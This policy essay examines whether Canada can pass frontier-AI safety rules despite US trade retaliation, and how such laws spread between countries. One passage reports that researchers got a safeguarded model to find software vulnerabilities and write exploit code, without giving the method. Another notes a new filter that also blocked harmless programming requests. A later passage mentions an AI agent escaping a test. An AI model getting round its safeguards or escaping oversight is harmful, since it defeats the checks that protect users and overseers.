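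Canada can still give good researchers a reason to stay and work on safety. Bengio's organisation LawZero, which aims to develop AI that is safe by design, is receiving $150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. OpenCanada suggests that governments and banks could also send AI systems to Canada for independent testing. British testers have already found weaknesses and persuaded developers to fix them, so skilled people may give Canada more influence than a threat to cut off electricity would.

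## How the United States can answer

If a country regulates American AI developers, the US government may respond. It could do so mainly by making trade more expensive for that country or by cutting off its access to American models. The US does not appear to have punished anyone for an AI safety law yet, so the evidence of how it might respond comes from disputes over digital taxes and online platforms, and from an American security order in June 2026 that was unrelated to foreign regulation.

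### Canada's digital services tax

In 2024 Canada passed a 3 percent tax on what large companies earn from Canadian users through online advertising, marketplaces and social media. It applied to companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and covered revenue back to 2022. Most of the money would have come from American firms such as Google, Amazon and Meta. Parliament's budget officer expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years.

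The first payments of Canada's digital services tax were due on Monday, 30 June 2025. On the Friday before, President Trump ended trade talks with Canada because of the tax and said he would announce a new tariff within seven days. Late on Sunday, the Canadian government said it would not collect the payments and would repeal the tax. The talks then resumed.

Canada gave way after two days, before the United States had imposed any tariff over the tax, and got little in return. The two governments missed their 21 July target for a trade deal. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 percent. Trump broke off the talks again in October, this time over a television advertisement in which Ontario quoted Ronald Reagan criticizing tariffs.

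The next dispute was over streaming. In May 2026 Canada's broadcasting regulator tripled what foreign streaming services must contribute to Canadian production, to 15 percent of their Canadian revenue. In *Digital Self-Sabotage* (2026), the Ottawa law professor Michael Geist reported serious concerns that the rule broke Canada's trade obligations, just before a review of the trade agreement. By July, Geist's *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat Canada Missed* (2026) listed streaming payments alongside the digital tax as issues on which Ottawa had "caved".

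### Threats against other governments

Trump has threatened many other countries over digital policy. In February 2025 he told his trade representative to consider reopening investigations of digital taxes in Britain, France and four other countries. In August he threatened to impose tariffs on any country whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, and to restrict exports of American technology and chips to it.

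| Government and policy | American threat | What Washington did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, digital tax, 2019–21 | 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of goods | Suspended the tariff before collecting it | Delayed collection, then kept the tax |
| Canada, digital tax, 2025 | New tariff | Broke off talks for two days | Dropped the tax |
| Britain, digital tax, 2025 | Investigation that could lead to tariffs | Signed a trade deal without settling the issue | Kept the tax |
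| Brazil, court orders against social networks, 2025 | 50% tariff | Imposed it with many exemptions, and sanctioned a judge | Held firm |
| EU, platform laws and fines, 2025 | Tariffs, and limits on named European companies | Barred a former commissioner and four campaigners from the US | Kept the laws and went on fining companies |
| South Korea, platform rules, 2025 | Higher tariffs in wider trade talks | Agreed a 15% tariff on most goods | Promised not to discriminate against US companies |

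Brazil suffered the harshest penalties, but digital policy was only part of the reason. Trump also wanted Brazil to drop its prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazilian judges convicted Bolsonaro anyway, and in November 2025 Washington exempted Brazilian coffee and beef from the extra tariff.

Dependence on the American market explains some of these results. The United States buys only about an eighth of Brazil's exports but around 70 percent of Canada's. The same threat therefore puts much more pressure on Canada than on Brazil, and Europe's decision to hold firm does not show that Canada could do the same.

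### The trade agreement

The trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico took effect on 1 July 2020 with a 16-year term. After six years, the three governments could agree to extend it for another 16. Geist reported in July 2026 that the United States had confirmed it would not renew the agreement, which he thought could lead to years of negotiations.

Despite the refusal, the agreement remains in force until 2036 unless a member withdraws, which takes six months' notice. But the three governments must now review it every year, and each review gives Washington a chance to object to a new Canadian law. Canada has a lot to lose, because most of its exports escaped American tariffs in 2025 by meeting the agreement's rules.

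### The June 2026 suspension of access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of approved partners for defence against hackers. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

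At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even one of its own employees in the United States. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

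In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the weakness was too minor to justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It later tested eight other models, and all of them could write the same code. One of them, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, so the order could not have kept this particular ability from China. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

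NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that some observers thought the order was political, because Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon over limits on military use. But the administration also asked OpenAI, which has better relations with the White House, to hold back its GPT-5.6 model.

The government lifted the controls in two stages:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use the models |
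|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign nationals | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations from the Mythos controls | The listed US organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | No immediate change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable | Fable users worldwide; Mythos still for selected organisations |

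Lutnick could change the June list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His letter of 30 June recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. He did not define a breach or give the company a right to a hearing or an appeal.

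Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to some new models, quick warnings about serious weaknesses in safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. The US government had thus secured a change to a frontier model's safeguards, for users everywhere, in under three weeks, though according to Anthropic the change made little difference to safety. None of the middle powers' demands has produced as broad a change so quickly.

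Geist concludes from the episode that the US government now decides who gets frontier models, when and on what terms. Under the published terms, Anthropic promised American agencies early access to future models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. This is somewhat narrower than Geist's description, which covers future frontier models in general. The company had also already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. Still, Geist is right that Canada has no guarantee of access.

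Canadians could use Fable again from 1 July, but BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic's Fable after US lifts ban* left open whether Canadian organisations had also regained access to Mythos. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had received access to Mythos just over a week before the ban. The EU waited a long time for Mythos before its cybersecurity agency got version 5, but not the newer 5.1, according to Techzine. Anthropic's own caution may explain part of that delay, because it had limited Mythos to selected groups since April.

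### Could Washington cut off one country?

The June order shows how quickly the government can act. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. An order against one country would be easier to carry out than the June order. A developer can't tell a Canadian in Texas from an American, but it can block accounts with Canadian billing addresses and connections from Canada. American customers would keep their access, so they would have less reason to complain.

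The legal basis is much weaker. Export law covers the release of technology to foreigners, and a person who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that answer as a release of technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress is considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that current law does not cover it.

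The department's best counterargument concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, but this worry is mainly about Chinese developers. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, which would be an odd reason to cut off Canada, an ally in NATO and NORAD.

An American court might therefore overturn an order against Canada, but perhaps not in time to help. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Washington may not need an order. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after the administration asked it to. A foreign government would find it hard to challenge a private request in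 court.

Cutting off allies is also unpopular in the United States. More than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from America and allied countries urged the government to lift the June restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. In Congress, Representative Sam Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter questioning the new use of export law. The administration is divided too. NDTV reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, a White House adviser, described one group that wants the whole world to use American AI and another that wants to hold back the strongest models. He belongs to the first group and admitted it was losing.

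### What retaliation does to the calculation

A government considering a safety rule has to weigh the expected benefit against the cost of running the rule plus the cost of retaliation times its probability. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would cost Canada C$100 billion, and a Canadian rule would lower the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. The rule would then be worth C$100 million a year. Suppose also that American retaliation would cost 0.1 percent of Canada's economic output, or about C$3 billion a year. Ignoring the cost of running it, the rule is worth passing only if the chance of retaliation is below one in thirty.

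These figures are invented, and the benefit is especially hard to estimate because nobody knows how likely such an attack is. But they show why a small risk of a trade dispute can deter a government from passing a useful law. The incentive is even worse if the rule makes a model safer everywhere. Canada has about 2 percent of the world's economy, so if the benefit is spread in proportion, a rule worth C$100 million a year to Canada is worth C$5 billion a year to the world. The world would gain more than the C$3 billion that retaliation would cost, but Canada would bear that whole cost itself.

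Canada could reduce its risk by passing the rule and repealing it if the United States retaliated. If the repeal took a month, the dispute would cost C$250 million. The attempt would be worthwhile if the chance of retaliation were below about 29 percent, counting only the first year and assuming that repeal would eliminate the rule's whole benefit. But each retreat makes the next threat more believable, and Canada has already retreated over the digital tax.

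The harm from losing access to a model depends on what Canadians could use instead. In June they still had Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models, and Fable was gone for less than three weeks. A year without any new American model would be far more serious, especially for the people who protect banks and power grids from hackers. Carney said after the June order that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", according to Gillies in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026). He wanted Canada to build more of its own technology and diversify its suppliers.

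New partners could also make a trade dispute less costly. In October 2026 Canada and the EU concluded a digital trade agreement and promised each other access to their cloud and AI markets, according to Geist's *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 281* (2026). But Europe cannot quickly replace the United States, which buys most of Canada's exports.

### Rules that are less likely to provoke a reply

Many of the policies in these disputes take money from American companies through digital taxes, streaming payments or large fines. A company can easily put a figure on its loss when it asks Washington for help. A duty to run a test or report an accident costs much less. Canada could also keep its fines moderate.

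A Canadian law that copied California's SB 53 would give developers little to complain about, because they already have to follow the same rules in California. The White House could still object, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But American officials would find it awkward to call a rule an attack on American business when the country's most populous state has the same one.

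Canada would find it hard to write a law that treats Canadian and American firms equally. A law that applies only above 10^26 computing operations would cover no Canadian company today, since Cohere is below that threshold. Washington could say that the law was aimed at Americans, as it said of the digital tax. A lower threshold might include Cohere and weaken the accusation, but it would also impose costs on the company Ottawa is trying to help.

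The American response also depends on what the rule covers. The people Washington barred in December 2025 had worked on online speech rules or campaigns that American officials called censorship. A duty to test AI models for manipulation could provoke the same accusation, but a duty to test whether they help with biological weapons probably would not, since the American government also worries about those weapons.

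The trade agreement also limits what Canada can demand. It forbids a member from requiring access to a company's source code as a condition of sale, although regulators may still ask for the code in a specific investigation. Canadian testers could work without the code by questioning a model through its normal interface. Canada could also accept the results of tests by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which checked Fable's safeguards in June. The US government would have little reason to object to the use of its own tests, but it might refuse to share the results.

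The mildest of these rules would achieve very little. A better choice would be a duty that is easy to meet and gives Canada something new, such as a duty to report directly to Ottawa when an AI agent escapes from a test in California.

### Signs that Washington may be less hostile

By the autumn of 2026, developers were asking for regulation. Anthropic had already written in *Redeploying Fable 5* that strong rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies and that governments cooperate worldwide. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him about the pace and promised to admit outside evaluators.

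A company that has publicly asked for such rules would look foolish for asking Trump to punish Canada for passing them. But OpenAI asked for American rules, so it could support a single US law and still oppose separate ones in Canada, Brazil and South Korea.

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A middle power could turn the same promises into law and argue that it was asking for nothing new. The administration might still object to making them compulsory, since Trump vowed that same day never to "stifle" AI.

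The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on advanced AI. The agreement makes it harder for American officials to argue that governments should not ask about such incidents. It could also leave middle powers worse off if the two governments settle matters between themselves without telling anyone else.

Washington also has limited capacity for trade disputes. The US trade representative has only a few hundred staff, and a formal investigation into a country's unfair practices can take a year. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs, which took away his quickest way to carry out a threat. The ruling left in place separate tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars, all of which Canada exports in large quantities. Many countries could probably pass a modest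 AI law without much attention from Washington, but American negotiators now have a reason to review Canada's laws every year.

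## How policies spread between states and how the spread is measured

A Canadian safety law would matter more if other countries copied it, because developers would lose more by leaving those markets and the US government would find it harder to punish several governments than one. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for cases where one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. A law that fails badly in one place, for example, may make others less likely to adopt it. Political scientists have studied diffusion since at least the 1960s, often among US states, which can write many of their own laws.

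### Four ways a policy can spread

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) describe four mechanisms for the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy: learning, competition, emulation and coercion.

A government learns when it sees what a policy did elsewhere and changes its mind about what the policy would do at home. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2024) gives an example from the late 1990s, when US state officials who had to insure poor children at a reasonable cost looked at how other states had done it. Politicians can also learn from a policy's political results. A New Zealand minister may care less about whether a Canadian law helped identify any dangerous models than about whether the government that passed it won the next election.

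Competition can spread a policy when states lose money by not having it. Some US states, for example, started lotteries because their residents were buying tickets in neighbouring states. Competition can also stop a policy from spreading, because lawmakers who fear that businesses will move away are less willing to copy labour or environmental rules. A country that hopes to attract data centres has a similar reason not to copy a strict AI law.

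In emulation, a government copies another government's policy to resemble it, often without checking whether the policy works. Simmons and colleagues cite a study of International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but ratification raised welfare spending only in the developed ones.

Coercion means that a more powerful government or institution uses threats or conditions to get another government to adopt a policy. The US federal government got states to raise the drinking age by threatening to withhold highway money, and the International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to its loans. Canada can't do this to larger economies, so it would have to rely on the other three mechanisms. A powerful state can also use coercion to stop a policy from spreading, as the United States has tried to do with digital taxes.

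The mechanisms are harder to separate in practice than in theory because several can operate at once. When a small country copies a British law, its officials may have read an evaluation of the law, worried about investors and wanted to look modern.

### Event history analysis

The standard method for studying diffusion is event history analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. The researcher makes a table with one row for each state in each year and records whether the state adopted the policy that year. After a state adopts, it drops out of the table, because it can't adopt the same policy for the first time twice. A statistical model then estimates what made adoption more likely. A simple version is:

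log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *X* + *c* × *S*

- *p* is the chance that a state adopts the policy this year if it hasn't done so yet. Dividing *p* by 1 − *p* gives the odds, and taking the logarithm keeps the estimated chance between 0 and 1.
- *a* is the baseline. It can differ from year to year, for example because the whole world has become more worried about a problem.
- *X* stands for the state's own traits, such as its income or the party in power, and *b* for how much they matter.
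- *S* is a weighted count of earlier adopters. Each other state gets a weight for how much attention this state is likely to pay to it, and *S* adds up the weights of the states that already have the policy. If the weights sum to 1, *S* runs from 0 to 1.
- *c* is the strength of the link between earlier adoptions and this one. If *c* is zero, the model has found no sign that states follow each other.

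Suppose a country has a 3 percent chance of passing a certain AI law in a given year when nobody else has one, and *c* is 1.5. If governments with 40 percent of the total weight then pass the law, *S* is 0.4 and the odds rise by a factor of about 1.8, which raises the yearly chance to 5.3 percent. Over ten years at that level, the country's chance of passing the law is 42 percent instead of 26 percent.

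Researchers have to choose weights that suit the mechanism they are testing. They use weights based on trade rivalry to test for competition, and on a shared language or religion to test for emulation. To test for learning, they need to know how well the policy worked in the places that already had it.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested all four mechanisms on local smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. When the share of a state's population living under a local restriction rose by 10 percentage points, the odds that another city in the state would adopt one rose by 49 percent, which they interpreted as learning. Cities were less likely to adopt a restriction if neighbours within ten miles had none, since restaurants might lose customers to them. A city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction if the nearest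 bigger city already had it, but this effect shrank by more than half once the model included the other mechanisms. Coercion from above could almost stop a policy from spreading, since a state law that forbade local restrictions reduced the odds of adoption by 94 percent.

Emulation also faded fastest. When Shipan and Volden predicted adoption from conditions two years earlier, the estimated effect of the bigger neighbour fell by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Smaller cities relied more on emulation, worried more about losing business and learned less from others. If countries behave the same way, a small ministry with few AI experts may copy a Canadian law because it respects Canada, but probably only soon after Canada passes it.

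A weakness of Shipan and Volden's measure of learning is that it counts how many people lived under a rule, not how well the rule worked. They argue that the measure is good enough for smoking rules, because health researchers found those rules effective and cities rarely repealed them, but there would be no such evidence yet for a new AI law.

### Why similar timing does not prove copying

If a dozen countries pass laws on AI agents in the year after the attack on Hugging Face, eleven may have copied the first, or all twelve may have reacted to the attack. Simmons and colleagues therefore start by assuming that each government decides on its own. A researcher who claims to have found diffusion has to show that domestic conditions and shared shocks together cannot explain the pattern.

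The shape of a policy's spread also doesn't establish whether governments influenced each other. New policies often follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off. The share of countries that were democracies followed one between 1980 and 2000, rising from under 30 percent to almost 60 percent. But governments that ignore each other can produce the same curve. If the pressure to act grows steadily everywhere and most countries need a moderate amount of it before they act, a few will act early, most at about the same time, and a few late.

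Similar governments also tend to make similar choices. Canada and New Zealand might pass the same law because their voters want the same things. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied 602 laws that US states adopted between the 1950s and 2020, and found that a state was more likely to adopt a law if nearby states had done so. When they controlled for voters' opinions in each state and migration between states, the estimated effects of geographic and demographic closeness fell by nearly half. Some of the apparent copying between neighbours may therefore have been the result of shared preferences.

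Governments may also copy from a common source. That study's main database includes 187 policies from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for all the states. Two states with the same text may both have taken it from the commission, or from a lobbyist who brought the same draft to each. Countries could likewise base their AI laws on international principles, and the first to do so would seem to be leading the others.

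Researchers can deal with some of these problems. Using a separate baseline for each year removes shocks that hit all states equally. It does not remove shocks that affect only certain kinds of states. A law that reuses unusual wording from an earlier one gives more direct evidence that a policy spread, as do officials who say in debate where they got the idea. DellaVigna and Kim warn that most of their results describe patterns and do not show cause and effect.

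Evidence that policies have become more alike, which political scientists call convergence, is also not enough to show that one state influenced another. Gilardi (2016) treats convergence as a separate subject from diffusion, and notes that researchers can also study how the abandonment of policies spreads. For example, a country might repeal its law because a neighbour's law failed.

### Whether good results lead to copying

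Going first is much more worthwhile if governments copy what works. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) looked for this kind of copying in the US Children's Health Insurance Program between 1998 and 2001. The federal government paid most of the cost, but states chose many of the rules. For each pair of states in each year, Volden checked whether one had changed its program to be more like the other's. Fifty states make 2,450 pairs because Ohio copying Texas is counted separately from Texas copying Ohio. This method can show which states the others copy, as well as when.

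States were more likely to copy successful programs than failing ones. Success mattered most when a change cut costs, and when legislatures rather than agencies made the change. This is encouraging for a first adopter, but a safety law usually adds costs, so even good results might persuade fewer governments. States also tended to copy others with similar politics, populations and budgets. However, the method can count one decision as many acts of copying, because a state that switches to a popular policy becomes more like every state that already has it.

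A policy's results also affected its spread between countries. *Learning From Others* (Gilardi, Füglister and Luyet, 2009) studies how 19 OECD countries changed the way they paid hospitals. The old system paid hospitals after they treated patients, based for example on the number of days patients stayed. The new one pays a fixed sum for each type of patient, so hospitals gain by treating people efficiently. Researchers at Yale developed its patient classification, and Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, adopted the system in 1983. Australia later made its own version, Germany adapted Australia's, and Switzerland decided to adapt Germany's.

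Using event history analysis, Gilardi and colleagues found that a country was more likely to switch when its existing system worked badly and when earlier adopters' experience suggested that the reform helped control public spending on health. Earlier adopters' results came to matter more over time, although the researchers had expected them to matter less as the new system became fashionable. Early adopters tended to have few veto players (people or institutions that can block a change).

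Gilardi and colleagues expect domestic politics to play a larger part in areas such as pensions and labour law than in hospital payment, a technical subject that rarely decides elections. They also describe earlier evidence on learning as mixed. Governments more often copied the foreign economic policies of countries with strong economic growth, and investment treaties spread faster when they seemed to attract foreign money, but both effects were moderate. The evidence on privatisation was ambiguous. Lee and Strang found that evidence that public sector cuts helped the economy led to more cuts, but evidence that they did harm had no effect, because it contradicted what economists and politicians believed at the time.

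An experiment can rule out shared causes better than any of these studies. In experiments published in 2021, a team led by the economist Jonas Hjort worked with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The team told a randomly chosen group of mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. A shared shock can't explain the difference, because the mayors were chosen at random. But hearing about research from economists is not quite the same as watching another government. A reminder letter is also cheap and brings in money, so it is far easier to adopt than a law that a powerful industry opposes.

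Governments will find it especially hard to learn whether a frontier safety law works. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a foreign policy is effective, and that a trial would succeed 80 percent of the time if it is and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. A successful trial should raise the minister's estimate to 64 percent. Now suppose instead that an effective policy would halve a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster. After a year without a disaster, the minister's estimate should rise only from 40 to 40.1 percent, because such a year was very likely either way. A first adopter that wants others to learn from its law needs results that appear sooner, such as dangerous faults that testers found and developers fixed.

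### Copying along party lines

Even clear results may not persuade a government with different politics. DellaVigna and Kim tested which kinds of similarity between states, such as geographic closeness, best predicted whether a state would adopt a law that others already had. For each kind, they checked whether more of the states most similar to a given state had adopted the law than chance would explain. The score runs from −1 to 1. For example, if 16 states have adopted a law and 5 of them are among a state's 15 nearest, the score for geography is about 0. If 10 of them are, it is almost 1.

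From the 1950s to the 1990s, geography was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law. In the 1970s its coefficient, which plays the same role as *c* in the formula above, was 0.36, compared with 0.10 for similarity in how the states voted for president. By the 2010s the coefficient for geography had changed little, at 0.42, but the one for voting had risen to 0.48. For states where one party controlled the whole government, adoption by other states under the same party had become the strongest predictor, at 0.64. For a state with a 5 percent chance of adopting a law in a given year, raising the score from 0 to 1 would increase that chance to 7.4 percent for geography and 9.1 percent for party control.

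Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes, shows the change. When it began in 1966, a state's voting record did not predict how soon the state would join. The 2010 health reform let states extend the program to more people, with the federal government paying all of the extra cost at first and 90 percent later. Republican-leaning states tended to expand the program late or not at all, even though a larger share of their residents would have benefited.

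DellaVigna and Kim could not measure how well most of the 602 laws worked. But in a smaller group of policies that economists had evaluated, they found that party politics had become more important for both effective and ineffective policies. They also found that when one party gained full control of a previously divided state government in the last two decades, the state became more likely to adopt laws associated with that party. This did not happen in earlier decades. Grumbach (2018), in *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers*, also found that party control and policy in US states became more closely linked between 1970 and 2014.

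Countries don't share parties the way US states do, so these figures don't carry over directly. A first adopter would still be wise to get support from several parties at home, so that foreign governments on either side of politics can copy the law without seeming to change sides. Small size need not stop a country from going first. DellaVigna and Kim found that larger and richer US states were no more likely to introduce new laws. California had the most first adoptions, but Connecticut, a small state, was also near the top, while Texas and Florida were in the middle.

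### A first adopter's total effect

A government that is deciding whether to go first can add the value of likely copies to the value of the law at home. For each other state, it multiplies the added probability of adoption by the effect the law would have there:

*T* = *D* + *q*₁*E*₁ + *q*₂*E*₂ + …

*T* is the total effect and *D* is the direct effect of the original law. For each other state, *q* is how much the first state's adoption raises its chance of adopting the law, and *E* is the effect if it adopts.

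Suppose one state's law directly adds 1 unit of safety and makes each of twenty other states 5 percentage points more likely to pass the same law. On average, one additional state passes it, so if copies work as well as the original, the total effect is 2 units.

| What the copies are like | Direct effect | Expected effect of copies | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as the original | 1 | 1 | 2 |
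| As strong, but one state's copy has ten times the effect | 1 | 1.45 | 2.45 |
| One-fifth as strong | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never enforced | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weaker than the law each state would have passed, a loss of 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Weak copies of a law remove most of the benefit of going first, and a copy can do harm if it takes the place of a better law. For example, a country that was about to require outside testing might instead copy a Canadian duty to publish documents, because a finished text is easier to pass. The effect of a copy should therefore be measured against what would have happened without it. If Australia would have passed the same law three years later anyway, Canada's effect was only to bring it forward by three years.

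The first adopter's example produces one extra copy on average, but if the twenty states decide independently, there is a 36 percent chance that it produces none.

An added probability of 5 percentage points may be too high. In the earlier example, where *c* was 1.5 and the yearly chance was 3 percent, a first adopter with the same weight as every other state would raise another state's chance of adopting the policy over ten years by only 1.7 points. An increase of 5 points would require nearly three times that weight. This calculation leaves out states that copy those that copied the first adopter, which would add to the 1.7 points.

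The effect of each copy may also depend on how many countries already have the law. In the firm's-choice model, leaving Canada cost a developer 2 percent of its profit and obeying the law worldwide cost 3 percent, so it left. If a second country of the same size made the same demand, leaving both would cost 4 percent, and the developer would do better to obey worldwide. That copy would achieve more than the original law did. Further copies would add little to safety unless one of the first two countries repealed its law.

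## Regulations that began in smaller states

Australia was the first country to require plain cigarette packs and the first to set a minimum age of 16 for social media. Britain started the regulatory sandbox for financial firms, and the Nordic countries were among the first to tax carbon emissions. Many governments have since followed them. Denmark also taxed saturated fat, but it repealed the tax after 15 months, and almost no other country copied it. These histories are a rough guide to what might happen to a Canadian law on frontier AI, but they are a biased sample because researchers rarely study laws that nobody copied.

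### Plain cigarette packs

Since December 2012, cigarette packs in Australian shops have been a drab dark brown, with large health warnings and the brand name in a standard typeface. The aim was to stop companies from using the pack as an advertisement.

A government review in 2016 found that the share of Australians aged 14 and over who smoked had fallen from 19.4 to 17.2 percent since the packaging changed. An economist working for the health department attributed about a quarter of the fall to the new packs. Australia had enlarged the health warnings at the same time, so the estimate covers both measures. Tax increases in those years also make the effect of packaging harder to isolate.

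The tobacco industry challenged Australia's plain packaging law on constitutional grounds, and the High Court rejected the challenge in 2012 by six votes to one. After the government announced the policy, Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary, then sought compensation under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. A tribunal dismissed the claim in December 2015 because it considered the move an abuse of the treaty, and it did not rule on plain packaging. Australia spent about A$24 million on the case and recovered half. Honduras, Indonesia and other tobacco-producing countries also complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled for Australia in June 2018. Tobacco Reporter (2024) dates the final appeal ruling to 9 June 2020, seven and a half years after the law took effect.

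Ireland and Britain approved plain tobacco packaging in March 2015, and France did so that December (Jenkins, Scollo and Greenhalgh's *11A.6 International flow-on effects*, 2019). The Canadian Cancer Society (2016) counted four countries with such laws in November 2016. The total rose to nine in 2018, to 21 in 2021 (Canadian Cancer Society's *Tobacco plain packaging momentum continues worldwide*) and to 27 in late 2025 (Tobacco Reporter's *Canadian Study Says Graphic Labels Growing*). Thailand, Slovenia and Canada had all passed enabling laws before the trade ruling, so the rapid growth after 2018 may not be a result of it.

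There is good evidence that other countries directly copied Australia's plain packaging for tobacco. Cyril Chantler, a doctor who reviewed the policy for the British government, visited Australia before reporting in 2014. France hosted a meeting of ministers from ten countries in July 2015. Israel's 2019 rules specify Pantone 448C, the shade of brown that Australia had chosen.

The lawsuits also made other governments wait. New Zealand introduced a bill in December 2013 but didn't pass it until September 2016, after Philip Morris had lost. On 8 July 2016, a tribunal dismissed a Philip Morris claim over Uruguay's other packaging rules. Five days later, the country's health minister said a plain packaging law was coming. In Canada, a parliamentary committee had recommended plain packs in 1994, when no country had them. American tobacco companies threatened to claim compensation under the North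 American trade agreement, and the government dropped the idea. Canadian packs didn't change until 2019 and 2020.

Some governments passed plain tobacco packaging laws but were slow to implement them. Jenkins and colleagues report that Georgia legislated in 2017 but began enforcement only in April 2025, and that Laos missed a deadline it had already extended.

Like frontier developers, tobacco companies are large foreign firms that can afford long lawsuits. But they can easily sell brown packs in one country and colourful ones next door, so Australia's plain-packaging law affected packs elsewhere only when other governments copied it. Dangerous abilities in a model are also harder for an inspector to check than cigarette packs in a shop.

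### Britain's sandbox for financial firms

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product on a limited number of real customers, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial technology in 2016 and accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied in the first two rounds.

In October 2017 the authority reported that about 90 percent of the firms that had completed tests in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, but it had picked the firms and was judging its own scheme. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later produced better evidence by comparing firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that had not. They found that entry raised the capital a firm attracted by about 15 percent. This helped the firms, but it does not show whether their customers were better off.

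Participation was voluntary, so nobody sued. Singapore, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Australia had their own sandboxes by the end of 2016, almost a year before the British authority published its first results. By late 2020, 57 countries had set up 73 sandboxes. The British authority signed cooperation agreements with its Australian and Singaporean counterparts in the spring of 2016 and later helped found an international network for testing products across borders.

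A regulator could often open a sandbox under its existing powers, at little cost, and announce that the country welcomed new business. Some sandboxes modelled on earlier ones attracted very few firms.

The British AI institute's tests work in a similar way, since developers take part in return for expert help. But the financial authority had more to offer, because a start-up can't legally handle people's money without permission, which makes temporary relief from the rules valuable to it. In most countries a frontier developer needs no licence to train or sell a model, so the government has no such requirement to relax.

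### Carbon pricing

A carbon price makes polluters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, through either a tax or permits they must buy. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990 at little more than one euro per tonne. Norway and Sweden followed in 1991 and Denmark in 1992. Good evidence of the effect on emissions took much longer to emerge. A 2019 study estimated that Sweden's carbon tax had cut its transport emissions by about 6 percent, based on a comparison with a weighted average of similar countries.

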